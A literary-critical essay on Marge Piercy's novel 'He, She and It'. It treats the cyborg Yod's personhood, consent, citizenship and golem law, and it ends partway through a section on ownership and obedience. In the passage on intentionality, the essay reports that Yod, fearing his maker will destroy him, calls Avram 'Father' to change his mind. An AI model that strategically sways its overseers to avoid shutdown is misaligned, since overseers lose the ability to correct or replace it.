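# Personhood and autonomy of the artificial being in Marge Piercy's "He, She and It"

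## The novel and the making of Yod

*He, She and It* is a science fiction novel by the American poet and novelist Marge Piercy. Its central figure is Yod, an artificial man whom a scientist secretly builds to defend a small Jewish town. Yod can think and love, and hates killing. Alfred A. Knopf published the book in New York in October 1991. Michael Joseph published it in London the following year as *Body of Glass*, and that edition won the 1993 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British science fiction prize, according to the *Piercy, Marge* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

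Piercy had wanted to write about a golem ever since her grandmother Hannah told her about the one in Prague. In Jewish legend, a golem is a man-shaped clay creature that a learned rabbi brings to life to serve or protect. Piercy told the Jewish Women's Archive in *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (2017) that she found her way into the story when she linked the golem with artificial intelligence. She read scientific papers on global warming, did as much research on AI, and consulted the AI laboratory at MIT, whose members liked the finished novel enough to produce a glossary of its Yiddish for non-Jewish readers. The corporations in the book grew out of a couple of years she had spent researching power structures as a founder of the North American Congress on Latin America. In her acknowledgments, she thanks a student in Chicago who, after she had begun writing, introduced her to cyberpunk,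 the branch of science fiction about computer networks and corporate power. She also says she borrowed freely from William Gibson, its best-known author.

### Norika in 2059

The story opens in January 2059 in Norika, the former United States and Canada. Famine and plague have killed two billion people, the seas have risen, and nobody can safely stay outdoors for long without protection. National government has collapsed, though elections are still held every two years for people to bet on. Twenty-three corporations, the "multis", divide the world among them and house their staff in domed enclaves. Yakamura-Stichen (Y-S), in the Nebraska desert, prescribes its employees' religion, the cut and colour of their business suits and how deeply they bow. Ambitious executives have surgery to match the face the company favours. Nine tenths of Norika's people live outside the domes in the Glop (short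 for Megalopolis), a slum that stretches from what was Boston to what was Atlanta, where gangs control the streets.

A few "free towns" survive between the two. They stand on the coast because no multi will risk building where hurricanes and floods strike. One of them is Tikva (Hebrew for "hope"), a mostly Jewish town where every citizen has an equal voice. *Woman on the Edge of a Genre* (Booker, 1994) explains that Tikva stays independent by making security software that several multis want to buy. It has few other defenses. The free towns are not supposed to own laser weapons, and the two young people guarding Tikva's gate carry dart guns.

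Shira Shipman, the main character, grew up there. She specializes in the interface between people and large artificial intelligences, and works for Y-S until a company panel awards custody of her small son, Ari, to her ex-husband, Josh. Her grandmother Malkah, who raised her, is a seventy-two-year-old programmer with a worldwide reputation and many former lovers. Malkah considers Avram Stein, who builds Yod, both a genius and a stubborn, arrogant old man. His son Gadi was Shira's first love and now designs imaginary worlds that customers of the entertainment industry enter with all their senses. Nili, a fighter with artificially enhanced muscles and reflexes, arrives later with Shira's mother, Riva, who steals data from the multis. Nili comes from the Black Zone, the part of the Middle East that a war in 2017 left uninhabitable to everyone but her people. They descend from "Israeli and Palestinian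 women who survived", a phrase quoted in *Feminist Memorializations in Marge Piercy and Rafael Carter* (Nguyen, 2022).

Josh takes Ari to a space platform, and Shira goes home to work in Avram's laboratory, teaching Yod to behave like a human being. She and Yod become lovers. When Y-S attacks Malkah inside the Base, Tikva's computer system, Yod fights off the attack. Y-S then invites Shira to a new custody hearing, which ends in bloodshed. She, Malkah and Yod break into the company's files and find that it has been plotting against Shira and the town all along. After a journey through the Glop, Shira and Yod go to the Nebraska enclave and bring Ari out, and Yod kills Josh there. Yod asks Tikva's council to recognise him as a person. Y-S demands that the town hand him over, and Avram sends him on a last mission that he does not survive.

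### The ban, and why Avram breaks it

Intelligent machines are everywhere in the novel's world. Houses talk, keep watch and play with the children, and robots sweep the streets and mend the pipes. But the law forbids intelligent machines in human shape. The ban followed the "cyber-riots", which Botelho (2017), in *I Am Also a Person*, traces to a fear that human-looking robots would take people's jobs. Booker similarly writes that early experiments set off violent demonstrations by people afraid of becoming obsolete.

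Fear for jobs does not quite explain why the ban covers only human-shaped robots, since robots of other shapes already do most of the dirty work. Waltonen, in *Loving the Other in Science Fiction by Women*, suggests that lawmakers may also have feared that people who grow up surrounded by responsive machines would fall in love with one that looks human. This is a guess, although Shira's later conduct fits it well. On either account, the ban exists to protect human beings rather than machines. It also does not prevent companies from making people more like machines. Y-S legally employs security guards known as "apes", whom it has given inhuman strength and speed through drugs, surgery and implants.

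Avram justifies making Yod as a way to defend Tikva. According to the Publishers Weekly review, someone is killing the town's programmers for the knowledge in its mainframe. Programmers plug in through a socket in the side of the head and project themselves into the network, where an attack on the projection can kill the body. Tikva therefore needs a defender who can fight both in the network and in the physical world. Botelho concludes that the novel presents the making of Yod as self-protection, not as hubris.

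Shira first saw a humanoid machine in Avram's laboratory when she was thirteen, fifteen years before the main action, so the present attacks can hardly be his only motive. Malkah is less sure of her innocence than Botelho is. In the story she records for Yod, she wonders whether she has been guilty of "great folly and overweening ambition", and remarks that a mind that has once conceived of something possible wants to see it done, whatever the damage. This remark comes in a chapter about a rabbi deciding whether to make a golem, where Malkah says that her own two years on a secret project help her understand his hesitation.

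### Ten models and two programmers

The machines are named after letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Shira saw Alef, named for the first letter. Yod, the tenth attempt, is named for the tenth. The Shalom Center notes in *Marge Piercy* that yod is also the first letter of God's name.

The nine models before Yod failed, some because they were too stupid and others because they were savagely violent. Molly Templeton, writing in the online magazine Reactor, attributes the violence to the shock of becoming conscious, which Yod remembers as terrifying. Such a machine has no infancy, so its knowledge, senses and drive to defend all switch on at once, and terror combined with that drive might lead to violence. Botelho instead describes a failure of judgement, in which the earlier models turned violent in circumstances they could not interpret. The two accounts are compatible, and Malkah's changes to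 the design address both causes.

Avram gave Yod a male body, great strength, logic and skill in both physical and electronic combat. In the best-known description of his plan, Malkah calls it "pure reason, pure logic, pure violence" (p. 148 of the Knopf edition), a phrase critics sometimes quote as if it were Avram's own specification. She had fallen out with him by the time Shira came home, and she adds that the world has barely survived the males it already has. Still, the record of the earlier models supports her. According to the Kirkus review *He, She, and It*, Avram brought her in to counteract the violence that had spoiled his previous work.

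Malkah first built a delay into Yod's systems so that he would become aware in stages, a rough substitute for growing up. In Reactor, Templeton credits this delay with making "all the difference". By her own account, Malkah then strengthened his love of knowledge and extended it to emotional and personal knowledge, so that he became curious about other people. She also added a need for connection with them. Finally, she gave him the ability to change himself, so he can rewrite some of his own programs and find ways around things he has learned to fear.

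This last addition matters for the rest of the book because it prevents either programmer from knowing exactly what Yod will become. Yod still has to learn most of what people know. He takes idioms literally at first, and he cannot go on patrol or mix with the townspeople until Shira has trained him in ordinary conversation. Malkah also continues to teach him. Avram has forbidden her to see Yod, so she leaves him messages in the Base, including a long tale about Joseph, the golem of Prague.

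Avram gives Yod force and Malkah gives him feeling, a suspiciously tidy division between father and mother. The publicity for *He, She and It* on Marge Piercy's website emphasizes this division by calling the cyborg "man-built" but "woman-programmed". Booker calls Yod intellectually androgynous. Templeton recognizes the risk of gender stereotype but argues that Avram and Malkah each pass on what they were taught to value by a society that tells men and women different stories. This answer is fair, if limited. It also fits the plot, in which Malkah, the supposed voice of feeling, is one of the best technical minds alive.

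### A weapon that has to understand people

Botelho finds an "unsolvable contradiction" in this design. Yod is useful only if he can live among people undetected, so he must be able to learn and think as they do. The programming that makes this possible also produces a sense of self and sympathy with others, which give him his own reasons not to kill. The same programming that makes him effective as Avram's weapon therefore makes him less willing to be one.

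Botelho's own essay contains a counterexample to the idea that the contradiction is unavoidable. In the film *Ex Machina* (2015), which she also discusses, an android called Ava persuades a young man that she has a mind worth saving, uses him to escape and leaves him to die. Ava passes without caring for anyone, so concealment alone does not require sympathy. In the novel, Yod's other task seems to require it. He has to protect people at close quarters and without supervision, so he must be able to tell a threat from a quarrel or a joke, and must mind if he gets it wrong. The nine failures are evidence that force without such understanding is useless to Tikva, but Piercy invented that evidence. She decided that Malkah's remedy would succeed, and no character tries to build a guardian with sound judgement and no feelings. Within the story, though, Yod needs an inner life because of his military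 purpose, and Malkah did not give him one simply out of kindness.

### Why "cyborg"?

Most readers of science fiction would call Yod an android, a wholly manufactured being in human form, and reserve "cyborg" for a human with machine parts. By that definition, Shira is a cyborg because she has a socket in her temple and a clock in her cornea, and Nili is a more extreme case. Piercy still calls Yod a cyborg, which presents him as more artificial than the people around him but not as a separate kind of being.

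The choice owes something to the American theorist Donna Haraway, whose essay Piercy calls "extremely suggestive" in her acknowledgments. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published as "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", Haraway (1985) set out to build an "ironic political myth" for socialist feminists. Its hero is the cyborg, a figure who belongs on neither side of the line between human and machine. Tikva's programmers follow the essay's practical advice, which Booker summarises as a call for feminists to fight for control of technology and not abandon it to the people who already have power.

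It is less clear whether Yod himself is a cyborg in Haraway's sense. Templeton thinks he is, since he is neither simply male nor simply machine. Booker finds him tamer than Haraway's cyborg. He argues that her cyborg is meant to be dangerous, whereas Yod is considerate, tireless and clean, and conforms to stereotypes about the ideal sensitive man. Booker therefore reads him as a parody of the perfect artificial women in Western stories since Galatea, the statue who came to life for her sculptor. Booker has a point about Yod's manners, but a corporation will go to war to get hold of Yod, which makes it hard to call him tame.

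If the line between human and machine does not settle how Tikva ought to treat Yod, some other distinction must. A tool exists to serve its user's purposes and has no claims of its own, like the robot that picks up litter in Tikva's streets. A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. The kitten that Shira rescued as a child from the lethal country outside the town had moral standing, though nobody would have thought it should vote. A person has the larger claim to be treated as an end and to make his or her own choices, and this definition does not require human biology.

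In a 2017 interview with the Jewish Women's Archive, Piercy asked whether shooting down a machine with advanced AI would be murder, and whether such an AI would be a slave whom we ought to free. In the novel, Avram seems to have answered already. He calls Yod "not a human person but a person" (page 76 of the Ballantine edition that Botelho cites). Yet Avram built Yod as a weapon and does not intend to release him from that work.

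## Yod's claim to be a person, and his relationship with Shira

When Shira starts work in the laboratory, she does not share Avram's view of Yod. She finds it absurd that everyone calls the cyborg "he" and asks her colleagues to be objective. Summerhawk's *He, She or It* quotes Yod's reply that "him" is correct because he is not a robot. Yod says he combines machinery with biological parts made in a laboratory, much as many humans combine flesh with machinery.

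Shira doubts that a machine can want anything, because wanting seems biological to her. In an early lesson she asks Yod whether he considers himself alive. He says he is conscious of his existence and adds, "I think, I plan, I feel, I react." He takes in nutrients and draws energy from them, and he asks whether his inability to get fat makes him less alive. Göksu (2019), in *A Feminist Subversion of Gender Binarism on Cyborgian Grounds*, also quotes his answer about reproduction, which is that he cannot have children, but neither can half the human population. By then Shira has caught herself thinking of him as "he".

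The case for Yod's personhood rests on the claims that he has experiences, reflects on himself, forms attachments, and revises his own aims. If all four are true, he has a life that matters to him and can make his own choices. The novel has scenes relevant to each claim, though some are much weaker evidence than others.

### What the scenes prove

Botelho judges Yod by three criteria for a human mind, which she takes from Victor Grech's essay on the "Pinocchio syndrome", the wish to become human. The first is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. The second is intentionality in the philosophical sense, meaning that beliefs and desires are about something outside the mind. The third is a hierarchy of needs, with food and safety at the bottom and love, acceptance and belonging at the top. Botelho finds all three in the novel, but the evidence is stronger for some than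 for others.

There is good evidence for Yod's intentionality. Shira tries to teach him about metaphor with a Robert Burns poem and discovers that he knows roses only from the dictionary, so she takes him outside to see her favourite sixty-year-old rosebush. Yod notices the thorns, decides that the plant is armed and tears it out of the ground. He is acting on a false belief, but a crude alarm can also mistake one thing for another, so his dealings with Avram are better evidence. Yod knows that Avram destroyed the earlier models for falling short and reasons that he could be next. He tells Shira that this is why he calls Avram "Father". He has chosen a word that might change Avram's mind.

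The novel also gives Yod a hierarchy of needs. He says that before he met Shira his strongest feeling was fear that Avram would destroy him, but that "this desire to be with you is stronger than fear". This fits Grech's account, in which love or loyalty can override the need for safety. Yod goes on to hope for a family with Shira and her son, which Botelho treats as a goal he set himself, and Avram did not build him for it. His later plea to stop killing is a larger change to the goals Avram gave him. His willingness to protect people is weaker evidence of attachment, because Avram programmed him to protect them.

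The novel mostly asserts that Yod meets the criterion of subjective experience. He says that he feels, and Shira comes to believe him. When she asks whether he can really experience pleasure, he asks how he could know that the word means the same to both of them. Shira admits that she has always wondered whether men feel what women feel. Yod's reply is partly fair, since nobody can inspect another person's pleasure. But men and women have good reason to trust each other's reports because they have similar nervous systems and a common ancestry. Yod shares neither with humans, and he tells Shira that his pleasure is "entirely in the brain" and answers no bodily need.

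Piercy tells the story from Malkah's and Shira's viewpoints in turn, as The Shalom Center notes, so the reader knows Yod only by what he says and does. A chapter narrated from inside his mind could have settled whether he is a person. Early on, Shira suspects that his emotions "might be simulacra", and nothing that happens later could strictly prove her wrong. But her suspicion becomes harder to maintain, because Yod is jealous and ashamed at moments when it does him no good, and he asks Shira whether he is only imitating behaviour that he can never match. A machine built only to pass as human would have little reason to raise that possibility, although Ava in *Ex Machina* might have raised it to win sympathy.

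In Botelho's view, Ava is indifferent to human beings and so fails a test that Yod passes. This makes affection part of the standard for personhood, but a ruthless human being is still a person. Yod's affection is evidence of how rich his mind is, though he would still have a claim to be a person if he disliked everyone in Tikva.

### How Shira changes her mind

Shira gradually comes to see Yod as a person. The first time she hugs him, it feels bizarre. She then finds that she can talk to him more easily than she ever could to Josh. Just before they become lovers, she decides to "treat him as a person, fully, because he was nothing less". Waltonen traces the change through the pronouns Shira uses for Yod, from "it" to "him" and finally to "mine".

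Waltonen explains Shira's attachment to Yod using David Levy's argument in *Love and Sex with Robots* that people grow attached to the machines they use often, until "the computer" becomes "my computer". The word "my" is awkward here, because owners use it as well as lovers. As a child, Shira found Malkah's talking house as real as a person, so she may have been ready to love a machine. If so, her love is poor evidence that Yod has a mind, because she would have become attached to him whether or not he had one.

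Waltonen considers the house sentient, and it has opinions, including a prejudice against Yod. It keeps reminding Shira that he is not human and should not behave as if he were. If thinking and feeling are enough for personhood, the house may have a claim too, but nobody in the novel discusses it. Yod's case is stronger because he forms new aims and wants a life beyond his duties. Still, his human shape surely makes his claim easier for Shira to notice.

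Shira also concludes that Yod is a person at a moment when she has a reason to want it to be true. Malkah considers him a person and enjoys his company, but she has been his lover too. Avram is in some ways a more convincing witness, because he calls Yod a person despite having strong motives to think of him as equipment.

### Frankenstein and the elements

Yod reads novels in his spare time to understand his own inner life. Gadi, jealous of his father's creation, shouts that people may as well call him "Son of Frankenstein". Yod does not recognise the name, so he downloads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and concludes that he is "just such a monster". Botelho points out that he had lived among friendly humans until then and had never encountered this view of himself. The scene is the best evidence that Yod reflects on what he is, because he recognises his own situation in a story about somebody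 else and is miserable about it. Darrell Schweitzer, in a Boston Phoenix review excerpted on Piercy's website, calls him the "most articulately introspective" monster since Shelley's.

Shira replies that everyone is unnatural now. She has implants in her eyes and a socket in her skull. Malkah has a device under her skin that regulates her blood pressure, and doctors have rebuilt her eyes twice. Avram has an artificial heart, and Gadi has an artificial kidney. Shira tells Yod that they are all cyborgs and that he is only "a purer form of what we're all tending toward".

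This is a good answer to the charge that Yod is unnatural, because if artificial parts made someone a monster, almost everyone he knows would be one. It is a weaker argument that he is a person. Avram already had a mind when he received his new heart, which only had to keep him alive, so his case does not show that a mind can arise in a wholly manufactured body. Yod raises another difference when he asks Shira what she was created to do. Her implants serve her own purposes, whereas Avram made all of Yod to serve Tikva's.

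Yod remains unhappy, and later tells Shira that she belongs to the earth and he does not. She answers that they are made of the same elements and differ only in how those elements are arranged. Each of them, she says, is using some of the earth's copper, iron, cobalt and hydrogen for a time.

Shira's chemistry is right, and it rules out a special ingredient in human bodies that Yod lacks. But the same elements make up the litter robot and the dart guns at Tikva's gate, and a corpse has almost the same composition as the living person it was an hour before. The difference must therefore lie in the arrangement, which Shira mentions only in passing. She doesn't explain which arrangements produce a mind, so we have to go back to Yod's conduct. Her aim is to comfort someone who feels that he has no place in the world, not to prove that he thinks, and the argument works rather well as comfort.

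### Consent, and Malkah's affair with Yod

Yod and Shira are first intimate inside the Base. He is shy about being artificial, but he declares his feelings after watching Gadi pay attention to her. He promises Shira that he is stronger and more intelligent than Gadi and far more eager to please her. When they make love, he tells her that touching and being touched matter more to him than the rest. He values sex as a form of closeness. Booker observes that Shira finds herself taking the aggressive role, which she had always associated with men.

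There is little doubt that Shira consents to the affair, since she knows what Yod is and could end it. Yod's consent is harder to judge. Shira is paid to teach him, and he has little experience of other people to compare with what she tells him. He also cannot refuse Avram's orders. Shira does not order him to love her, and the fact that he speaks first is some evidence of consent. His eagerness shows that he wants her, but he may still have been unable to turn her down.

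Yod's earlier affair with Malkah raises the problem more sharply. Waltonen describes her as his first lover, and Malkah tells the story herself. Göksu presents the episode as a test of his sexual abilities, but the passages Summerhawk quotes sound much more like pleasure. Malkah calls the plan to seduce him "marvelously mischievous". She reasons that he is breaking no taboo, since no woman gave birth to him, and that he lacks the fear and mistrust of women that men learn from being raised by them. She reports that he "was delighted to be able to fulfill his programming". She ended the affair because she was tired of the flesh and did not want to put so much effort into any lover, "not even a cyborg programmed by me to satisfy myself".

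Malkah helped to design Yod's desires, then slept with him and took his delight as a sign that all was well. His delight cannot settle the matter, because she helped to produce it. Her point about birth does not help much either. Sex between a parent and an adopted child is wrong although they share no blood, in large part because the parent has had so much power over what the child wants and fears, and Malkah had more of that power over Yod than any parent has over a child.

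Summerhawk is untroubled by this. She reads both affairs as a reversal of the old order in which men are the subjects of sex and women its objects, and she admires Malkah for controlling her relationship with Yod from beginning to end. But the reversal still leaves Yod as the object. Malkah is more critical after his death, when she speaks of "the crime we committed against him by the very act of programming him" for other people's purposes, though she cannot regret having known him. She means his whole design and does not single out the affair. Yod never accuses either woman, and in his last message he calls them his friends, his life and his joy.

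### Can a designed desire be one's own?

Humans are born needing affection, and the need would be no freer if they had chosen it. Yod's need is therefore not foreign to him merely because it came from outside him. Malkah gave him a general need for connection, but he picked out Shira himself. He compared himself with his rival, worried that his feelings were imitation, and went on wanting her. Because he has examined this desire and kept it, it is about as much his own as most people's desires are.

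Writing in Reactor, Templeton argues that stories program human beings as surely as code programs Yod, and her best examples come from Shira's life. Malkah brought Shira up to believe that for ten generations the women of their family had given their children to their own mothers to raise. Malkah had invented this tradition to hide the fact that Riva was not interested in being a parent. Shira also tells herself that she can never love in the same way again after Gadi, until loving Yod proves her wrong. As she teaches Yod to act like a person, he helps her undo some of her own programming.

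The Shalom Center asks a similar question on a larger scale: whether billions of years of chemical, biological and social evolution have made robots of us all. These comparisons show that outside influence does not disqualify anyone from personhood, but they do not show that all influences are alike. Malkah, unlike evolution, had plans for Shira, but her story about the family was a lie meant to spare a child's feelings, and Shira could discover, resent and discard it. Malkah's work on Yod went deeper, and by her own account she did part of it for her own satisfaction. Even if the resulting desire is fully Yod's own, Malkah may have wronged him by designing it for her use.

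Templeton hopes that if a cyborg can reprogram himself, we all can too. Yod might have been able to weaken his need for closeness, but he never tries, so readers cannot know. Templeton also acknowledges that Yod completes his programming, and that his programming and his control over his own story cannot be separated. This makes Yod a doubtful model for self-reinvention, since he can choose whom to love but cannot remove the part of his design he most hates.

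### The perfect lover

When Riva hears about the affair, she compares it to a relationship with a dildo. Shira is angry that her family discuss Yod in front of him "as if he were a piece of furniture". Some of the novel's admirers come closer to Riva's view than they probably intend. Marleen Barr, whose praise in American Book Review also appears on Piercy's website, calls the book a "woman-centered fantasy" and lists "the perfect lover/father" and homes that need no housework among its attractions. Barr means this as a compliment, but it groups Yod with household conveniences.

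Much in the novel supports her. Shira thinks of Yod as "a beautiful instrument of response and reaction". He takes his pleasure mainly in giving it, as Malkah programmed him to. Booker compares him with Davy, an artificial man in Joanna Russ's novel *The Female Man* whose owner keeps him mainly for sex, though Booker finds Yod much more human and complex. Shira enjoys knowing that Yod will not decide tomorrow that she is not good enough or that he wants someone else. She thinks he has "the reliability of a well-designed machine", then at once reproaches herself for being unfair, because he is more sensitive to her than any man has been. His sensitivity does not resolve the difficulty, since a very sensitive machine might still be unable to leave her.

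Yod offers more than perfect service, which alone would make him only a tool. He pities himself, resents Gadi, wants to be a father to Ari, and kills Ari's actual father. Barr is also describing what Yod does for Piercy's readers, and a character can gratify readers while having purposes of his own inside the story. Booker's view that Yod parodies the made-to-order woman is more useful here, since it gives readers who are uneasy about Galatea reason to be uneasy on Yod's behalf too.

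After Yod's death, Shira finds that she has what she needs to build him again, perhaps with a few improvements. She is tempted to make herself a perfect lover, but decides against it because she "could not manufacture a being to serve her, even in love".

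## How Tikva debates his status

For most of the book, the people of Tikva have no view on whether a cyborg can be a person, because they do not know that one lives among them. Avram introduces Yod as his nephew, as Botelho notes. Yod stands guard and goes about the town like any other resident, though Avram would rather keep him in the laboratory. In the middle chapters, Yod clears out a basement room in Avram's building and announces that he will live there. Avram reluctantly gives in, but he dismisses Shira's view that Yod should also receive wages.

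### On the way to synagogue

Yod starts going to synagogue because he sees that Shira needs company and the service needs people (Piercy, *Body of Glass*, the 1992 British edition of the novel, pp. 357–358). Shira believes that her mother, Riva, is dead (Riva later turns out to be alive), and goes to the Synagogue of Water every morning to say kaddish, the mourner's prayer. Kaddish requires a minyan, a quorum of ten adult Jews, which is hard to assemble.

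One morning Avram realises that Yod is leaving to help make up a minyan. He objects that a machine cannot be counted, and cites a ruling from "sixteenth-century Poland" that a golem does not count. Shira answers that for centuries nobody would have counted her either. She tells Avram, "You made him a Jew as my foremothers made me", and adds that Yod chooses to practise Judaism as she does. Avram replies that a machine is a machine, just as "a chair is a chair", and that choice is irrelevant. Yod says that he does make choices, and that he now chooses to leave because they are late. Avram has changed his position, since he earlier called Yod a person, though not a human one.

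Botelho describes Yod leaving the service "tormented by doubts". In the novel, the conversation she refers to takes place on the way to the service, and Yod sounds more thoughtful than tormented. He tells Shira that he sometimes feels he belongs, because he is doing something people have done for three thousand years. At other times he feels estranged. Talk of a Creator makes him think of Avram, whom he cannot worship. But as he understands Judaism, what one does matters more than what one is, and he can carry out the commandments as well as anyone born to them. He is troubled most by being a weapon while the congregation prays for peace. Shira replies that he is one "only for defence", though she knows this is a weak answer.

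### Two complaints and a confession

The secret comes out through a labour dispute. By chapter 41, Yod is patrolling the Base for twelve hours a day and the edge of the town for another eight, which leaves him four hours to himself. Several neighbours, who think he is human, notice his hours and lodge a complaint of overwork on his behalf. Gadi separately tells the council that Yod gets no pay. Gadi knows what Yod is, and since the two have been rivals over Shira, it is hard to tell whether he wants to help Yod or embarrass Avram.

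Yod is already on the council's agenda when Avram decides to tell the council everything. He considers it his duty to explain the danger, and he now knows that Y-S is interested in the town because of his work. Malkah wishes he had been open from the start. She and Avram both sit on the council and will have to admit they have been lying for two years.

The council has nine members: five adults chosen by lot, the three overseers of the Base (Malkah, Avram and Sam Rossi) and the head of security. Shira expects Malkah and Avram to stand aside, which would leave seven to decide. Most would be ordinary residents, but the head of security would be deciding whether to give up the town's best guard.

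Shira hopes the council will at least stop Avram from working Yod twenty hours a day. She believes that if its members realise Yod is a conscious, feeling person, they will free him. She dreads the gossip about her machine lover but resolves to fight for him anyway. Yod is less hopeful and makes the best case against his own citizenship. He tells her he may not be able to be a citizen because Tikva has chosen to be peaceful, while he was built to take "a keen pleasure" in violence and does. He also wonders whether the council will let Avram treat him however Avram likes because Avram made him.

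At the hearing, Yod asks the council to release him from the duty to kill. In his plea, which Botelho quotes from page 375 of the Ballantine edition, Yod admits that he is a cyborg but insists that he is also a person: "I think and feel and have existence just like you". He stresses what he shares with the townspeople, although his private doubt was about what sets him apart. The request partly addresses that doubt, since a Yod who no longer had to kill would fit better into a peaceful town, even if he still had a taste for killing.

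### Does he become a citizen?

Botelho writes that Yod's personhood, and therefore his right to choose, "is not recognized". But Nguyen writes that Tikva accepts him as a citizen and holds him responsible for civic duties such as patrolling. Both can be right only if they are describing different stages of the story and different kinds of acceptance.

Nguyen's description fits Yod's daily life before Avram's confession, when his neighbours treat him as one of themselves, but not his legal position. That is still open on the eve of the hearing, when Shira thinks the council will decide whether he is "a citizen of Tikva or Avram's tool". The patrols are poor evidence either way, because Yod works at Avram's command and nobody pays him. Nguyen also says that the stories Yod hears and reads sharpen his longing for citizenship, which suggests that he does not yet have it.

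The plot supports Botelho on the outcome. Avram can still send Yod on his last mission, and Yod says in his farewell message that people who become soldiers can sometimes choose whether to obey, but that he could not. For him, an outright refusal by the council would have had the same result as a failure to decide in time.

Still, Nguyen notices that Yod has found a family, which the legal result leaves out. Shira has introduced him to Ari as the boy's stepfather, and Yod tells her that he had never been happy before then. Outside the household, though, his acceptance rests on a false identity. The neighbours who complain about his hours believe he is a man, so their complaint does not show that they would object to overworking a cyborg.

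### Rest, wages and a vote

The debate about whether Yod is a person conflates several claims, some of which need much less proof than others. The complaint that he is overworked requires only that he has moral standing. Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a Jewish legal opinion approved by a committee of Conservative rabbis, mentions that the commandment to rest on the Sabbath covers a household's animals. Even someone who thought Yod had only the moral standing of an animal could therefore object to his working twenty hours a day.

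Yod's plea to stop killing requires more, because it assumes he has a conscience, but it does not require citizenship. Nili is a visitor to Tikva, and nobody supposes Avram may order her to kill for the town. Wages are less urgent for Yod, who tells Shira that he needs only a closet and somewhere to put his equipment. But pay would acknowledge that he works for the town and is not just a piece of its machinery.

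Citizenship would give him a share in governing. Arthur Waskow, in a 1992 review republished by The Shalom Center, asks whether a cyborg can be a citizen and vote in Tikva's town meeting. Piercy told Waskow years later that her novel grew from an idea in one he had tried to write in about 1965, which included an independent Jewish commonwealth in New England.

There are defensible reasons to delay giving Yod a vote. He is at most about two years old. More seriously, Avram programmed him to obey absolutely, so giving him a vote might give Avram a second one. The council would have to free Yod first, which is what he asked for. It could have freed him and left the vote for later.

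### Could he count in a minyan?

Waskow also asks whether a cyborg can be a Jew and count in a minyan. He leaves the question open, but rabbis had already considered it for golems. The ruling Avram cites is real, although he seems to have the date wrong. According to family tradition, Rabbi Elijah of Chelm made a golem in the late sixteenth century. His descendant Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi gave the ruling in a responsum (a written answer to a question of Jewish law), which Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) dates to 1712.

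In this text, his responsum 93, Ashkenazi asks whether a man created by means of the *Sefer Yetzirah*, a mystical work about combining letters and numbers, can count as one of the ten. The argument against is that God says in Leviticus that he will be sanctified among the children of Israel, and a golem is not descended from them. The argument in favor is that the Talmud treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, and another teaching holds that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring. Shira's claim that Avram made Yod a Jew is close to the argument in favor, provided Avram counts as righteous.

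Ashkenazi uses a story from the Talmud to argue that a golem cannot count as the tenth man for prayers. The sage Rava made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him, got no answer and told him to return to his dust. Ashkenazi says this was not murder, because he reads the ban on bloodshed in Genesis as protecting only people formed inside another person. But Zeira would still have been wrong to destroy something useful, and a golem that could complete the ten would have been useful, so it cannot have counted. Jewish Journal's account bases the ruling on Zeira not being a murderer, but in Nevins's translation it depends on usefulness. A test of usefulness is a troubling precedent for Yod, whose maker destroyed earlier models when they fell short.

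Later authorities disagreed about what a golem is. J. David Bleich counted four positions in a 1998 article on cloning, excerpted on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts:

- Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, and possibly Ashkenazi himself gave a golem the status of an animal.
- The commentator known as the Maharsha and Rabbi Gershon Leiner held that it would be human if it could speak.
- Rabbi Zadok ha-Kohen considered it human even without speech.
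- The author of *Zofnat Pa'aneah* denied that it was a living creature at all, which is roughly Avram's position on chairs.

Yod would be human on the second and third views, since he talks fluently. Zadok even seems to accept that Rava's golem was a Jew, because a righteous Jew had made it, though Zadok thought it had no soul. He also suggests that Zeira destroyed it because he feared it would keep growing and wreak havoc. If so, its destruction doesn't show whether it was human. Yod may well be dangerous, as Avram warns the council, but many people are dangerous too, so the warning doesn't show whether Yod is human either.

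The Sefaria page also quotes a 2003 proposal by John Loike and Rabbi Moshe Tendler, who would recognise a being as human if it was formed within or born from a human, shows moral intelligence, or can have offspring with a human. Yod fails the first and third conditions, but his distress at praying for peace is a good sign of moral intelligence. Being recognised as human would not be enough to admit him to the minyan, because he must also be Jewish. He would still need Shira's argument that Avram made him a Jew, or some other grounds for inclusion.

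Nevins, writing about real machines, concludes that they may follow commands "but they do not become humans, much less b'nei brit", or members of the covenant. A robot might fetch a prayer book, but only someone for whom the ritual is a sacred obligation can perform it. Nevins thinks this takes capacities such as compassion, gratitude and reverence, and he says that present machines have no sense of self, obligation or guilt. Most of this does not fit Yod, who worries about his obligations and feels guilty about killing. But Nevins also holds that people can manufacture intelligence but not a soul, and nothing Yod does could answer that objection. Yod's belief that deeds matter more than being would not satisfy Nevins, who is asking who performs the deed.

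The regulars at the Synagogue of Water count Yod on those mornings because they think he is Avram's nephew, so they never have to consider any of this.

### A peaceful town and its weapon

Tikva gives all its citizens an equal voice, but that does not settle who should be a citizen. A community can treat its members as equals and still wrongly exclude others, as Shira implies when she reminds Avram that the minyan once left her out.

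The council has some excuse for hesitating. It has just learned that two of its own members deceived it, that the town is harbouring an illegal machine, and that a multi is interested in the work that produced Yod. A careful council might want time to think before creating a new kind of citizen. It has less excuse for keeping Yod on duty twenty hours a day, or making him kill, while it thinks. The townspeople expect an attack, and Yod guards them while they sleep, so everyone who hears his case has something to lose by freeing him. Malkah and Avram can stand aside because of their interest in the outcome, but the town could not vote if everyone with an interest did the same.

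Tikva is less peaceful than Yod suggests when he expresses doubt about becoming a citizen. He fears that he does not belong in a peaceful place, but the town relies on him to do much of its fighting. Nili is also training residents for combat, and Malkah has noticed the children playing at war with Y-S.

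## Ownership, obedience and the right to refuse

Avram does not need the council's permission to use Yod. He conceived the project, built the body and kept going through nine failures, and he thinks this makes Yod his. But Malkah wrote much of the programming that made the tenth model work, so if making something confers ownership, she owns a good part of Yod too. Avram could hardly take his claim to court, since the law forbids building such a machine. Parents also make people, and this gives them duties to the child rather than ownership.

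In practice, Avram's ownership depends on what he built into Yod. Yod has to defend Tikva and obey Avram's orders, even an order to destroy himself. Avram also made him enjoy fighting. Nguyen notes that Yod feels "intense pleasure" in combat against Y-S drones and fears that pleasure. This is the worst of the controls because it makes part of Yod want to fight, whereas he could obey an order and still hate what he was doing.

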